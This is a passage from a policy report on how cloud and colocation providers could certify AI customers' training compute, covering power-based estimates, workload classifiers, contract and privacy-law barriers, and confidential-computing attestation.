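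Extra checks could reduce the bound to 5.9%, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations in the same example. The inspector would have to rerun the declared work on trusted hardware, know the clock speed of the customer's chips, and assume that any hidden work resembled one of two realistic AI workloads. Inspectors have no reliable way to observe the clock speed, and without it, rerunning the work barely lowers the bound. The measurements come from single A100s, using the chip's own energy counter. A meter on a whole building would also count the energy used by cooling and power conversion, adding to the uncertainty.

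### What a colocation operator can measure

Without a record of chip-hours, a colocation operator first has to work out how many chips are in the hall. It can start from the power it has agreed to supply, how much the tenant actually uses, the floor space and the network cables leaving the building.

Take a hall that can supply 50 megawatts to computing equipment, with cooling on a separate supply. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, gives power ratings for current Nvidia servers, which include the processors, memory and fans around the AI chips. An eight-chip H100 server has a rating of 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.28 kilowatts per chip. Dividing 50 megawatts by that figure gives about 39,000 H100s. The same calculation for two newer chips gives different totals:

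| Chip | Server power per chip | Chips in the hall | 16-bit ceiling for 90 days | At 40% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.28 kW | 39,000 | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| B200 | 1.79 kW | 28,000 | 4.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.9 × 10²⁶ |
| GB200, liquid-cooled | About 1.5 kW | 33,000 | 6.4 × 10²⁶ | 2.6 × 10²⁶ |

If the operator does not know the chip model, the ceiling alone varies by a factor of two, and the range of possible totals is much wider if the number format and utilization are also unknown. H100s running 16-bit arithmetic at 20% utilization would perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. GB200s running 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilization would perform more than ten times as many. The operator therefore could not tell from the size of the hall whether its tenant had crossed 10²⁶ operations.

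Other companies' chips add to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates that a Google data center in Nebraska, which uses several generations of TPUs, has the computing capacity of 199,000 H100s on 237 megawatts. Epoch AI expects it to have the capacity of 904,000 H100s on 395 megawatts by late 2028. At those ratios, a 50-megawatt hall would have the capacity of 42,000 H100s with today's mix of chips and 114,000 with the 2028 mix.

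The operator's electricity meter gives a better figure for power use than the hall's maximum supply, because tenants rarely use all of that supply. According to Epoch AI, AI data centers use 60–80% of their capacity on average, and cooling and other overheads add 20–50% to the power needed for the computers. Epoch AI estimates some sites' power from satellite images of their cooling equipment, and TechSpot reports that these estimates can be off by as much as a factor of two. The operator can avoid that error by reading its own meter, but the reading doesn't show which chips used the power.

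Two tenants with identical electricity bills could therefore fall on opposite sides of a compute threshold. By Parshall's estimates, a busy H100 server draws about 80% of its rating, so the 20,000 H100s in the earlier example would use about 20 megawatts before cooling. About 14,000 B200s would draw the same amount. Over 120 days at 40% utilization, the H100s would perform 8.2 × 10²⁵ operations and the B200s about 1.3 × 10²⁶.

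The operator can infer something about a tenant's chips from the building, but not a chip count that an officer could vouch for. Parshall estimates that 20,000 H100s would occupy at least 4,000 square meters, not including cooling equipment. A tenant that drew the same power in half the space would probably have newer, denser machines. The operator would also know whether it had installed liquid cooling, which the most efficient current servers require. If the network cables include a fast link to another building, the tenant could be using the hall for only part of a larger run.

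An officer of the colocation company could truthfully certify the tenant's name, the lease dates, the power supplied and consumed each month, the floor space and the external connections. A chip count would normally have to come from the tenant, and the certificate should identify it as the tenant's figure. The lease could require the tenant to report the model and number of its chips and allow the operator to inspect them. After an inspection, the officer could certify a ceiling on the tenant's compute, much as a cloud provider could.

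Without the tenant's help, the operator could rule out a large training run only in a fairly small hall. Even at full speed in 4-bit arithmetic, the GB200s in the table would need about 2 megawatts to reach 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. An operator that supplied less power than that could certify that no tenant using those chips, or less efficient ones, had reached the threshold in that period. Regulators would have to lower the 2-megawatt limit as manufacturers released more efficient chips.

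## Telling training from other uses of the same chips

A customer that has rented enough capacity to cross a compute threshold may not have crossed it. The 20,000 H100s in the earlier example could train one large model, train many small ones or run a chatbot, and only the large training run could exceed a threshold of 10²⁶ operations per run. A customer can also switch between uses, for example by training a model for two months and then serving it from the same machines.

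The provider would need workload classification to work out which of these happened. No known law requires it, and the Commerce Department's 2024 draft doesn't prescribe any tools for it.

### How training differs from serving users

In a large training run, each chip processes its share of the data, exchanges results with the others and starts on the next share. No chip can move on until the slowest has finished, so thousands of them compute and pause almost in unison, about once a second. *EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for smoothing the resulting swings in power use, describes a job on 50,000 GPUs that might draw 35 megawatts while the chips compute and 7 while they communicate. Grid operators can detect such cycles. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted* (2026) reports that a year of measurements by the utility Dominion included a cycle that repeated about every 2.5 seconds and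 was at first mistaken for a stability problem.

Serving users is less regular than training. Requests arrive at unpredictable times, and the software adds new ones as others finish. Reading a prompt takes a burst of arithmetic, while the speed of writing the answer, one token at a time, depends mostly on how fast the chips can get data from memory. Unlike serving, training also involves working out how to adjust each weight, which takes about twice as much computation as making the prediction.

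Heim and colleagues expected a provider hosting a frontier training run in 2024 to see tens of thousands of chips in use, fairly steady utilization, regular patterns of communication between machines and little traffic to the outside world. Cluster size is now a weaker sign of training, because operators also serve users from very large sites such as Abilene.

The network traffic most distinctive of training stays inside the data center. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that chips exchange training results over the cluster's internal network, where an outside observer can't see them. A data-center landlord normally can't see them either, but a cloud provider often can, because it controls the network switches. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests switches as one place to take measurements.

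### Comparing the customer's declaration with the data

Heim and colleagues sketch a procedure that starts before any customer arrives. The provider lists the hardware configurations it offers that could train a frontier model efficiently, which may be only a few. It runs or simulates known types of jobs on each one and records the readings. It then uses these labelled examples to write simple rules or to train a classifier, a program that learns which readings go with which type of job. Providers with similar hardware could pool their examples.

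Once a customer for one of these configurations has passed the identity check and declared its intended use, the classifier runs automatically on the usage data. If the customer declared inference and the usage is classified as inference, the provider has no particular reason to look further. If the classification differs from the declaration, or the classifier's confidence is low, staff investigate. They may find an innocent explanation, such as a test the customer forgot to mention.

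### What the experiments found

Heim and colleagues cited a classifier accuracy of 95%, but warned that it might not carry over to real frontier workloads. The figure comes from *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022), which used data from an MIT supercomputer. That data was released with *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which reported 93% accuracy. But all 3,430 labelled jobs were training jobs, and the task was to identify which of 26 neural-network designs each one was training. The chips, Nvidia's V100s, are also several generations old. These results are encouraging about how much usage data can reveal, but they don't show that a provider can tell training from serving users.

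*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests whether training can be told apart from other work on the same chips. Rahman and Tajdari ran 1,404 jobs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining. They recorded nine standard readings from each chip every second, including its power draw, temperature and memory use. Their classifier is a random forest, which takes a vote among 400 decision trees.

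The classifier correctly judged whether a chip was being used for training in 98.2% of 30-second stretches of data. It detected 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other activity. It was at least 99.4% accurate on chip models it had not learned from. However, the largest jobs ran on only eight GPUs, and a frontier run uses thousands of times as many.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used an external sensor instead of the chip's own readings. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier sorted the samples into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models that were not among its examples. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in the chip's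 power during the weight update.

A colocation operator can't normally attach probes to a tenant's machines, but it can meter the building. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the regular training cycle in a whole facility's power draw. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs over five-minute periods, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter must take at least two readings a second, so monthly billing totals are useless.

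All the facility data in that study came from a simulation, because real measurements at that scale are proprietary. Training may be harder to detect in real buildings. Equipment like EasyRider, which protects the grid from sudden swings in power draw, would flatten the cycle before it reached the building's main meter. The operator would then need a second meter closer to the chips.

### Why most of a classifier's flags can be wrong

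Because reportable training runs are rare, a classifier with an error rate of only a few percent can still produce mostly false flags. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large rentals, 20 of which involve a reportable run, and its classifier mislabels 5% of the rentals in each group. It flags 19 of the 20 reportable rentals (20 × 0.95) and 49 of the other 980 (980 × 0.05), so only 19 of its 68 flags, or 28%, are correct.

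The table repeats the calculation with Rahman and Tajdari's error rates. In the last row, the error rate is 5% again, but the provider first uses its billing records to rule out 950 customers that rented too little capacity to reach the threshold. In every row, all customers without a reportable run are serving users.

| Classifier | Reportable runs flagged | Other rentals flagged | Share of flags that are right |
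|---|---|---|---|
| 5% error both ways | 19 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 28% |
| Rahman and Tajdari's error rates | About 20 of 20 | 30 of 980 | 40% |
| 5% error both ways, after checking billing records | 19 of 20 | 1 or 2 of 30 | 93% |

Rahman and Tajdari found that 97% of their classifier's flags were correct, but 62% of the jobs in their experiment were training. In this example, the billing records help more than the better classifier because they remove most of the innocent customers before the classifier can wrongly flag them.

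The billing check matters even more with a more realistic mix of customers. If 300 of the 980 other rentals were for training small models, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would correctly label nearly all of them as training, so only about 6% of the rentals it flagged would be reportable runs.

About 49 of the 68 flagged customers in the first row had not trained reportable models, so an executive could not certify that all 68 had. A flag is still a reason to question a customer, and 68 inquiries are manageable. The classifier is wrong about only one of the 932 customers it leaves unflagged, but the executive still could not safely sign a statement that the provider had found every reportable run. If the classifier has an independent 5% chance of missing each of the 20 runs, it has a 64% chance of missing at least one. At Rahman and Tajdari's rate, that chance is still about 20%.

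These calculations treat each rental as a single decision, but the experiments classified only seconds or minutes of data at a time. A 120-day rental contains 345,600 half-minute stretches, so at a false-alarm rate of 3.06% an innocent customer would be flagged more than 10,000 times. The provider therefore has to combine many readings into one verdict. Kimpson and colleagues did this for 24-hour periods and got three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days that had no dominant training run.

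Combining readings works well if the errors are random, but it doesn't help with a customer whose legitimate work always resembles training. Kimpson and colleagues give the realistic example of servers working through large batches of stored requests, which can repeat a cycle of computing and communicating much like that of training.

### Reinforcement learning

The classifiers sort training and inference into separate categories, but in reinforcement learning both are part of the same job. A language model makes many attempts at a problem, for example in mathematics or programming. A program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer's software adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Writing the attempts takes the same kind of computation as answering a user.

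Suppose the developer with 20,000 H100s uses 15,000 of them to write attempts and 5,000 to update the weights. A classifier might correctly label the first group inference and the second training. Over 120 days, the 5,000 training chips could perform at most 5.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 16-bit arithmetic, while all 20,000 could perform up to 2.1 × 10²⁶. Whether the developer crosses the 10²⁶ threshold may therefore depend on whether the law counts the operations used to write the attempts.

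Network data could show that the two groups of chips belong together, because the second has to keep sending updated weights to the first. Very little of the generated text would leave the cluster, which is unusual for a service with outside users. But a company analysing its own documents in bulk would also send little text out.

The 2026 experiments do little to show how well this would work. Rahman and Tajdari's breakdown of their training runs has no category for reinforcement learning, and Gargiulo and Kulp recorded only variants of ordinary fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for rules. One reason is that models can become more capable by using more computation while they answer. A certificate that covered only training would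 omit this computation.

### Customers who disguise their work

A customer that wants to avoid a reporting duty can try to disguise training as something else. Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguise over five rounds, retraining their classifier after each, and then measured how well it detected a family it had not been trained on. Detection averaged 95.2% when the evader had no inside knowledge of the classifier, but fell to between 43% and 87% when the evader had studied an earlier version. A provider would therefore have good reason to keep the classifier's details from its customers, although a regulator would need to see them.

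Training was harder to disguise on several chips than on one. The classifier detected at least 99.6% of the disguised training that ran across multiple GPUs. This result is encouraging for frontier-scale monitoring if it holds on clusters much larger than eight chips.

Disguising training also takes extra computing time. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, it slowed training by 28% to 69%. Their classifier detected the most successful disguise 48–88% of the time, but adding a rule aimed at the weight update raised this to at least 98%. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the strongest disguise escaped detection in 13% of day-long runs. In a separate test on a small model, training with the same technique took 93% more computation to reach the same result.

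With that slowdown, a 120-day run would take about 232 days on the same chips, and the provider would bill for all 232. The customer would look less like a developer training a model, but its compute total would nearly double. It is uncertain whether a frontier developer would face the same slowdown, because the test model had only 30 million weights.

The provider also has to be able to trust the readings. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud customer doesn't control the host machine's operating system, but a bare-metal customer does and could forge the readings. An external probe avoids this problem, and a cloud provider can fit one because it owns the machines. Chips that sign their own readings might eventually solve the problem too.

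### What "consistent with the declared use" means

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested whether a chip was doing what its operator had declared, rather than whether it was training, so the method doesn't need examples of training to learn from. Kimpson recorded the current drawn by one H200 while it read prompts, wrote answers and sat idle, then built a model of normal activity from the recordings. The monitor raises an alarm if later readings repeatedly differ too much from the recorded ones.

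The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including disguised training. On a test day, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

The recordings have to cover everything the customer may legitimately do. When Kimpson left prompt-reading out of them, the monitor flagged all of it. Recordings made on one day also worked poorly on other days. If the recordings contain undeclared training, the monitor can later miss hidden training while appearing to work normally. The provider would have to supervise the recording and occasionally test the monitor with known training jobs.

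Scale is another problem, because Kimpson used a small model on one chip. If each of 20,000 chips raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, the provider would receive more than 2,000 an hour. It would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for alarms from many chips at once.

An alarm in this system indicates undeclared work, which may not be training. During harmless non-AI work, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. It also flagged a job that ran training computations but discarded every weight update, so the model never changed. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads inspectors to investigate but does not establish a violation.

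An officer could use a classifier or a monitor of this kind to support some statements in a provider certificate, but not others:

| Statement | Does workload classification support it? |
|---|---|
| The usage data were consistent with the customer's declared use | Yes, for the machines and dates the provider monitored |
| The data did not match the declaration, and the provider investigated | Yes |
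| The customer trained a model | Only as a probability, until the provider has other evidence |
| The customer did not train a model | No |
| All the training belonged to one run above the threshold | No, this also needs a compute total and evidence of which machines worked together |
| The model is safe, or the customer used it for a stated purpose | No |

Baker and colleagues list workload classification among the less robust checks that could supplement their main verification methods. Even data that perfectly match a developer's declaration can leave the purpose of the computation unclear. For example, a developer could declare inference and spend four months generating text for reinforcement learning. The readings could be consistent with the declaration, and an officer could truthfully certify that they were.

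## Customer confidentiality and certifying without reading customer data

Developers guard their code, training data and finished weights, because anyone who copies the weights gets the model without paying to train it. A provider's officer can sign a certificate without seeing any of these. The certificate may still have to include the number of chips, the rental dates and the total compute, and a rival could learn a lot from those figures.

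### What the size and timing of a run reveal

Suppose a rival learns that the developer in the earlier example performed 8.2 × 10²⁵ operations on its 20,000 H100s. A common rule of thumb since 2022 is to train on about 20 tokens per weight. At six operations per weight for each token, the total is 120 times the square of the number of weights, so the rival can estimate that number:

√(8.2 × 10²⁵ ÷ 120) ≈ 8.3 × 10¹¹

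The estimate of 830 billion weights is higher than the 500 billion in the earlier example, but in the right range. The dates may be even more useful, because a rival that knows when the training ended can expect a new model in the following months and time its own release accordingly.

Companies already keep such figures secret. In April 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent capacity from CoreWeave, a specialist AI cloud. CoreWeave's chief executive called it a multibillion-dollar contract, but the companies would not disclose the precise financial terms, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave’s AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026).

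Anthropic's suppliers include two of its rivals, Amazon and Google. The standard customer agreement of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, expressly allows each side to develop products that compete with the other's. These providers would learn nothing new from issuing a certificate based on billing data, since they already know how many chips they supply. But a provider that classified a rival's workloads as training or inference could learn roughly how much of the rival's capacity serves paying users. Heim and colleagues also warn that some readings from inside the machines could expose details of the customer's data.

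CoreWeave rents out chips to developers, so it has less to gain from a customer's secrets. But its customers include OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, and each would worry about its plans reaching the other two through CoreWeave.

### What cloud contracts allow

Under its standard agreement, updated in June 2026, AWS may access or use a customer's content only as necessary to provide or maintain the service, or to comply with the law or a binding government order. It may disclose content to a government only under the same legal exception, and it must tell the customer about the demand unless the law forbids it. An AWS officer therefore could not open a customer's files just to check a certificate.

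The promise covers content, and AWS handles account information separately under its privacy notice. Chip-hours are not content in any ordinary sense, so the promise would not prevent a certificate based on billing data. It probably would not prevent one based on power or network readings either, because AWS needs those to run the service. The agreement's general confidentiality clause protects only AWS's information, not the customer's.

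Large developers can negotiate much stricter terms. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, covers bare-metal machines and allows CoreWeave to look at OpenAI's data only when a law, regulation or binding demand requires it. CoreWeave has "no obligation (or right)" to assess the data for material subject to particular legal requirements.

The contract also limits telemetry, the automatic readings that a provider takes from its equipment. CoreWeave may collect statistics about its own performance, such as uptime, error rates and capacity utilization, but only if nobody can use them to discover OpenAI's data or confidential information. CoreWeave could perhaps use the utilization figures to estimate compute, but a classifier designed to find out what OpenAI was doing would probably breach the clause.

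Billing data is confidential too. Under CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI, the agreement itself, its terms and every order form are secret, and so is confidential business information that CoreWeave learns by observation. CoreWeave would breach the contract if it volunteered a certificate stating how many chips OpenAI had ordered, and the cap on damages for most claims would not apply. CoreWeave later filed the agreement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which made its existence public, but removed passages it treats as confidential.

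CoreWeave may disclose OpenAI's confidential information when a law or regulation requires it. It must then try to warn OpenAI in time for a legal challenge, and may disclose only what its lawyers think the law requires. This exception would cover a certificate that Congress required, but probably not one that CoreWeave supplied under a voluntary program, such as the White House commitments of September 2026.

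Other clauses limit what the provider could do after discovering an undeclared training run. If OpenAI uses the machines unlawfully or breaks the acceptable-use policy, CoreWeave cannot end the agreement on those grounds and can only claim compensation if somebody sues over the violation. It can suspend the service for nonpayment, agreed maintenance or events outside its control, but for any other reason it needs a court order or a binding demand from law enforcement or a regulator. An authority that wanted CoreWeave to cut off a customer for an undeclared run would therefore have to order it to do so.

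CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta gives the provider more freedom. CoreWeave may monitor Meta's use of the service and compile statistics for its own business purposes, as long as the statistics do not identify Meta. It could use this data to help develop a classifier, but a certificate about Meta would identify Meta. Almost everything CoreWeave learns about Meta is confidential, again except for disclosures the law requires.

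### The Stored Communications Act

American customers also have some protection they don't need to negotiate. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 applies to companies that offer the public electronic communication, storage or computer processing. Its U.S. Code section *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records* distinguishes the contents of communications from records about the customer.

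A provider generally may not disclose contents to anyone. It may give records, which would include invoices and probably usage readings, to private parties but not to a US government agency. The exceptions include the customer's consent, emergencies that threaten someone's life, and disclosures needed to deliver the service or protect the provider's rights.

As a result, a cloud company could break federal law by voluntarily giving the Commerce Department a certificate that names a customer and states its chip-hours. The Act would allow the company to give the same figures to a private auditor, or even to the customer's competitor, though contracts usually prevent that.

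The government can also demand information under a neighboring section of the U.S. Code, *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*. An agency with subpoena power can obtain basic details such as the customer's name, types of service and source of payment. For most other records it needs a court order or a warrant. Congress designed these powers for individual investigations, and they do not require providers to file a certificate every year.

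Commerce based its 2024 proposal on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president require reports under oath about the transactions it covers. A court might have to decide whether such a rule would override the Stored Communications Act. Congress could avoid the dispute by adding an exception to the Stored Communications Act for provider certificates, as it has already done for the reports of child sexual abuse material that providers send to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

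The Act might not cover some certificates. A statement that no customer crossed the threshold is not obviously about any particular customer, unless the provider is known to have only one large customer. The Act probably does not apply to a colocation operator that supplies space and power but no storage or processing. It is less clear whether a cluster built for one developer counts as a service "to the public".

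### European data protection and laws against foreign disclosure

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about living people, including the names and home addresses of a company's beneficial owners and often the IP addresses its employees log in from. It does not normally cover a company's chip-hours or a building's power draw. A provider could avoid most GDPR problems by naming only the company in the certificate and keeping details about individuals in its own files.

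Training data is much harder, because it often includes text and images about identifiable people. The cloud provider usually handles such data on the customer's behalf and may do so only on the customer's instructions, unless EU or member-state law requires otherwise. A US statute does not qualify for that exception, so a US provider that inspected a French customer's training data to comply with one could face a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide revenue.

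Sending personal details to the United States raises a further difficulty. Heim and colleagues write that the EU's top court struck down two agreements on transatlantic data transfers because they did not adequately protect Europeans' privacy. The EU's General Court upheld a third in September 2025, and the challenger appealed.

Some laws also restrict what business information companies may give foreign authorities. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required cloud providers to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU where this would conflict with European or national law. A French law of 1968 makes it a crime to give foreign authorities commercial or technical information that could harm France's sovereignty, security or essential economic interests. China forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement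 agencies without official approval. Depending on the facts, any of these laws could block a certificate, even one based only on invoices.

The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities demand data that American providers store abroad. In a finding reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access*, Congress acknowledged that foreign law may forbid disclosures that US law requires, and pointed to international agreements as a solution.

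### Trade secrets and public records

Business information can be a trade secret under US law if it is valuable because others do not know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. Code and weights clearly qualify, and the size and schedule of an unannounced training run may. A provider that disclosed any of this information without authority could be sued. Disclosure required by statute is generally lawful, so trade-secret law would mainly affect voluntary certificates.

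Public-records law applies once the government has the certificate. Anyone may request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, but agencies can withhold confidential commercial information. In 2019 the Supreme Court made withholding easier by ruling that companies need not prove that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. Federal employees who leak trade secrets can go to prison for up to a year.

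| Source of the barrier | Certificate based on billing data | Certificate based on telemetry | Certificate based on content |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS standard agreement | Content clause does not forbid it | Probably not forbidden | Forbidden unless the law requires it |
| CoreWeave contract with OpenAI | Forbidden without consent or a legal duty | Same, with limits on collecting the readings | Forbidden unless the law requires it |
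| CoreWeave contract with Meta | Forbidden without consent or a legal duty | Same, though CoreWeave may collect readings for internal use | Forbidden unless the law requires it |
| Stored Communications Act | Cannot volunteer it to a US agency without consent | Probably the same | Cannot give contents to anyone without consent or another exception |
| GDPR | Restricts details about individuals | Rarely relevant | Restricts inspection of personal data |
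| Laws against foreign disclosure | May forbid it | May forbid it | May forbid it |
| US trade-secret law | Possible liability if voluntary | Possible liability if voluntary | Liability likely if voluntary |
| US public-records law | Does not forbid it | Does not forbid it | Does not forbid it |

### Ways to disclose less

A statutory duty would solve more of these problems than any other single measure. It would satisfy the contracts' exceptions for disclosures required by law, and it could include its own exception to the Stored Communications Act. Congress would have to specify each item in the certificate, because CoreWeave may disclose only what the law requires. Congress would also have to require providers to collect any telemetry they need, because a statute that covered only information they already had would leave CoreWeave's limits on collecting data about OpenAI in place. A US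 statute would not override French or Chinese law.

Getting customers' consent would be faster than passing a law. A developer could agree in its cloud contract that the provider may certify its identity, chip-hours and rental dates. The Stored Communications Act would then allow the provider to send those records to the government. Heim and colleagues propose that providers explain in their terms of service what usage data they collect, how they store it and what they use it for. AWS can change its standard terms by posting a new version, though a court might not accept continued use of the service as consent. A customer with as much bargaining power as OpenAI can refuse, so a voluntary scheme might miss the largest training runs.

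The provider can also make its answers less precise. If the certificate gave only a range of 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations, the rival's calculation would put the model's size anywhere from 290 billion to 910 billion weights. A statement that the customer stayed below 10²⁶ operations would reveal even less. The authority would also learn less, since it couldn't distinguish a developer just below the threshold from one far below it.

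A series of yes-or-no answers can still reveal roughly how much computation a customer used. If the authority could choose a new threshold each time, ten answers would narrow a range of 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations to within about 1%. Monthly certificates would also show in which month a customer crossed the threshold. A statute could prevent both by fixing the threshold and requiring only one certificate a year, but the authority would then learn about a dangerous run late.

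A provider that competes with its customers could give the certification work to a separate compliance team that would not discuss customers with the staff who develop the provider's models. This would protect new information, such as the results of workload classification, but not the number of chips, which the sales and data-center staff already know. A large cloud company can afford such a team, but a start-up with 30 employees may not have enough people to separate the roles. The officer who signs the certification also has to see some of the evidence, and in most companies that officer has commercial responsibilities.

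The provider could instead send invoices and usage readings to a neutral audit firm, which would give the authority only its conclusion. The Stored Communications Act allows providers to give records to private parties, but CoreWeave would still need OpenAI's consent or a legal duty to disclose them. If the government appointed the auditor and directed its work, a court might treat the auditor as part of the government. An auditor with files on several frontier developers would also be an attractive target for spies.

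A statute could limit what the government does with the certificates by exempting them from public-records requests, setting a date for deleting them and barring the agency from sharing them for unrelated purposes, such as tax or immigration enforcement. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers might report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. That would protect most customers, but the government would no longer get a regular signed statement that nobody had crossed the threshold.

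Foreign developers might prefer to report to their own governments. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) proposes that governments share selected information under agreed rules, while American cloud companies confirm only that the developer has notified its government. For a French developer, an AWS officer could certify that the customer had notified the French authorities, without telling the US government anything about the size of the training run. This depends on other governments setting up a reporting system, and it does not cover developers in countries outside the agreement.

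### How confidential computing works

These measures limit who sees the information, but an officer still has to rely on invoices, telemetry or the customer's word. With confidential computing, the chip itself could supply signed evidence about a job that the provider cannot read. The procedure has five steps:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in each chip and issues a certificate that others can use to check its signatures.
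2. When the machine starts, the hardware computes a digital fingerprint of the software it loads. Changing one character of the program changes the fingerprint.
3. A checker sends the machine a random number. The chip signs the number together with the fingerprints, so nobody can reuse an old answer. This signed statement is an attestation.
4. The checker confirms that the signature belongs to a genuine chip, that the manufacturer has not revoked the chip's key, and that the fingerprints match approved software.
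5. The customer releases the keys that decrypt its code and data inside the protected part of the machine. The provider's staff and software cannot read them there.

The customer, the provider, a regulator or an outside company can check an attestation. At present the customer usually does this, to make sure the provider cannot read the data. For the provider to issue a certificate, the customer would have to share attestations with the provider or the authority.

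The approved software would include a small measuring program that ran alongside the training. It could count the tokens and operations and take fingerprints of the dataset and the finished weights. At the end, the protected machine would sign the results. The developer could disclose the exact number of operations or only that it was below 10²⁶. If a regulator later obtained a copy of the model, it could compare the fingerprint of that copy's weights with the signed one to confirm that this was the model the developer had trained.

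Heim and colleagues hope that developers could also use the technique to prove that they ran a particular safety evaluation. An attestation identifies the measuring program but does not establish that it counts correctly, so somebody has to inspect the program first. Attestations also cover only the chips that produce them. If 15,000 of the 20,000 H100s supplied attestations, the other 5,000 could still have done undeclared work. The officer's count of chips would show how many attestations were missing.

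### Performance, attacks and lost visibility

Companies already use confidential computing to run finished models. Nvidia built it into the H100, and several cloud companies offer it. Apple and Google use protected machines to answer some of their users' AI requests. No developer appears to have publicly used it to prove the size of a frontier training run to a regulator.

How much this protection slows the chips depends heavily on the job. In 2024 Zhu and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 7% for typical language-model requests on H100s, and almost none for larger models and longer texts. Training across several chips slowed much more, because the chips had to encrypt the results they exchanged. In 2025 Lee and colleagues found that each training step on four protected GPUs took eight times as long on average, and more than 40 times as long in the worst case. No frontier developer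 would accept such a slowdown. Nvidia designed its newer Blackwell chips to encrypt the links between GPUs directly, and advertises nearly the same speed with protection as without it.

The security of the signing keys is a more serious problem for a certificate. In October 2025 academic researchers announced TEE.fail, an attack on recent Intel and AMD server processors. With physical access to a machine and less than $1,000 of equipment, they extracted keys and could forge attestations. They also showed that the attack undermined the protection of Nvidia GPUs attached to those processors. Chipmakers generally do not promise to resist such physical attacks.

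When the provider and developer might collude, a regulator can't assume, as a cloud customer usually can, that the provider won't tamper with the machines. The provider has the physical access needed to do it. Locked cages, tamper-evident seals or inspections would make tampering harder, but the evidence would then again depend partly on people guarding the building.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose adding equipment made specifically for verification to data centers. They also propose building a separate data center, checked by all parties, where computers could test claims about a training run without exposing its secrets. They think governments could not verify compliance with rules on data-center computing today, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

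Confidential computing also hides information the provider could otherwise see. On H100s, the protected mode normally turns off the performance counters, because an attacker could use them to infer what the chip is doing. The officer would lose the best measure of utilization but keep the billing records, electricity readings and volume of network traffic. Confidential computing would therefore weaken the certificate unless the developer supplied a signed count in return. A rule could require customers above a certain capacity to run the measuring program if they use the protected mode.

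### The surveillance objection

Critics object to making cloud companies inform on their customers. Businesses trust these companies with medical records, unpublished research and other secrets, and may trust a company less if it must monitor its customers for the government. Heim and colleagues accept that governments would have strong incentives to misuse an oversight scheme. They cite a Chinese law that requires companies to assist the intelligence services, and US surveillance orders that gave the government access to more than 40,000 Microsoft accounts in 2022.

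Supporters can reply that providers already collect most of the data, and that a yearly certificate with a few figures about a few very large customers would be a small addition. Heim and colleagues found that some providers' published privacy policies even allow them to share customer records with outside companies for marketing. But a customer may reasonably mind a government agency having the information more than an advertiser having it, because the agency can fine or prosecute the customer.

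The confidentiality objection is much stronger against workload classification than against a certificate based on invoices. US law requires providers to report child sexual abuse material when they learn of it, but does not require them to search for it. A duty to classify workloads would go further by requiring providers to search. Many of the classifier's flags could also be wrong, so a provider that passed them straight to a regulator would report innocent customers. Letting customers explain a flag before the provider reports it would reduce this harm, but would also warn guilty customers.

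American courts have allowed some duties of this kind. In 1974 the Supreme Court upheld rules that made banks keep records and report large cash transactions. In 2015 it struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, because hotels could not get a neutral review before complying. A certificate with fixed contents resembles the banks' reports. If the authority could also demand the provider's underlying records at any time, the provider would probably need a chance to challenge the demand before complying.

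Foreign customers and governments have different worries. Allison and Triolo describe a report to President Emmanuel Macron in which French AI experts warned that the American plans threatened privacy and trade secrets, and could "reinforce American dominance". Allison and Triolo expected such complaints to encourage European rules that favor local cloud companies. They thought American officials could answer that the reporting duty would at first affect only a handful of foreign developers, most of which had already agreed to share information voluntarily. That answer is weaker now than in 2024 because many more companies can afford large training runs.

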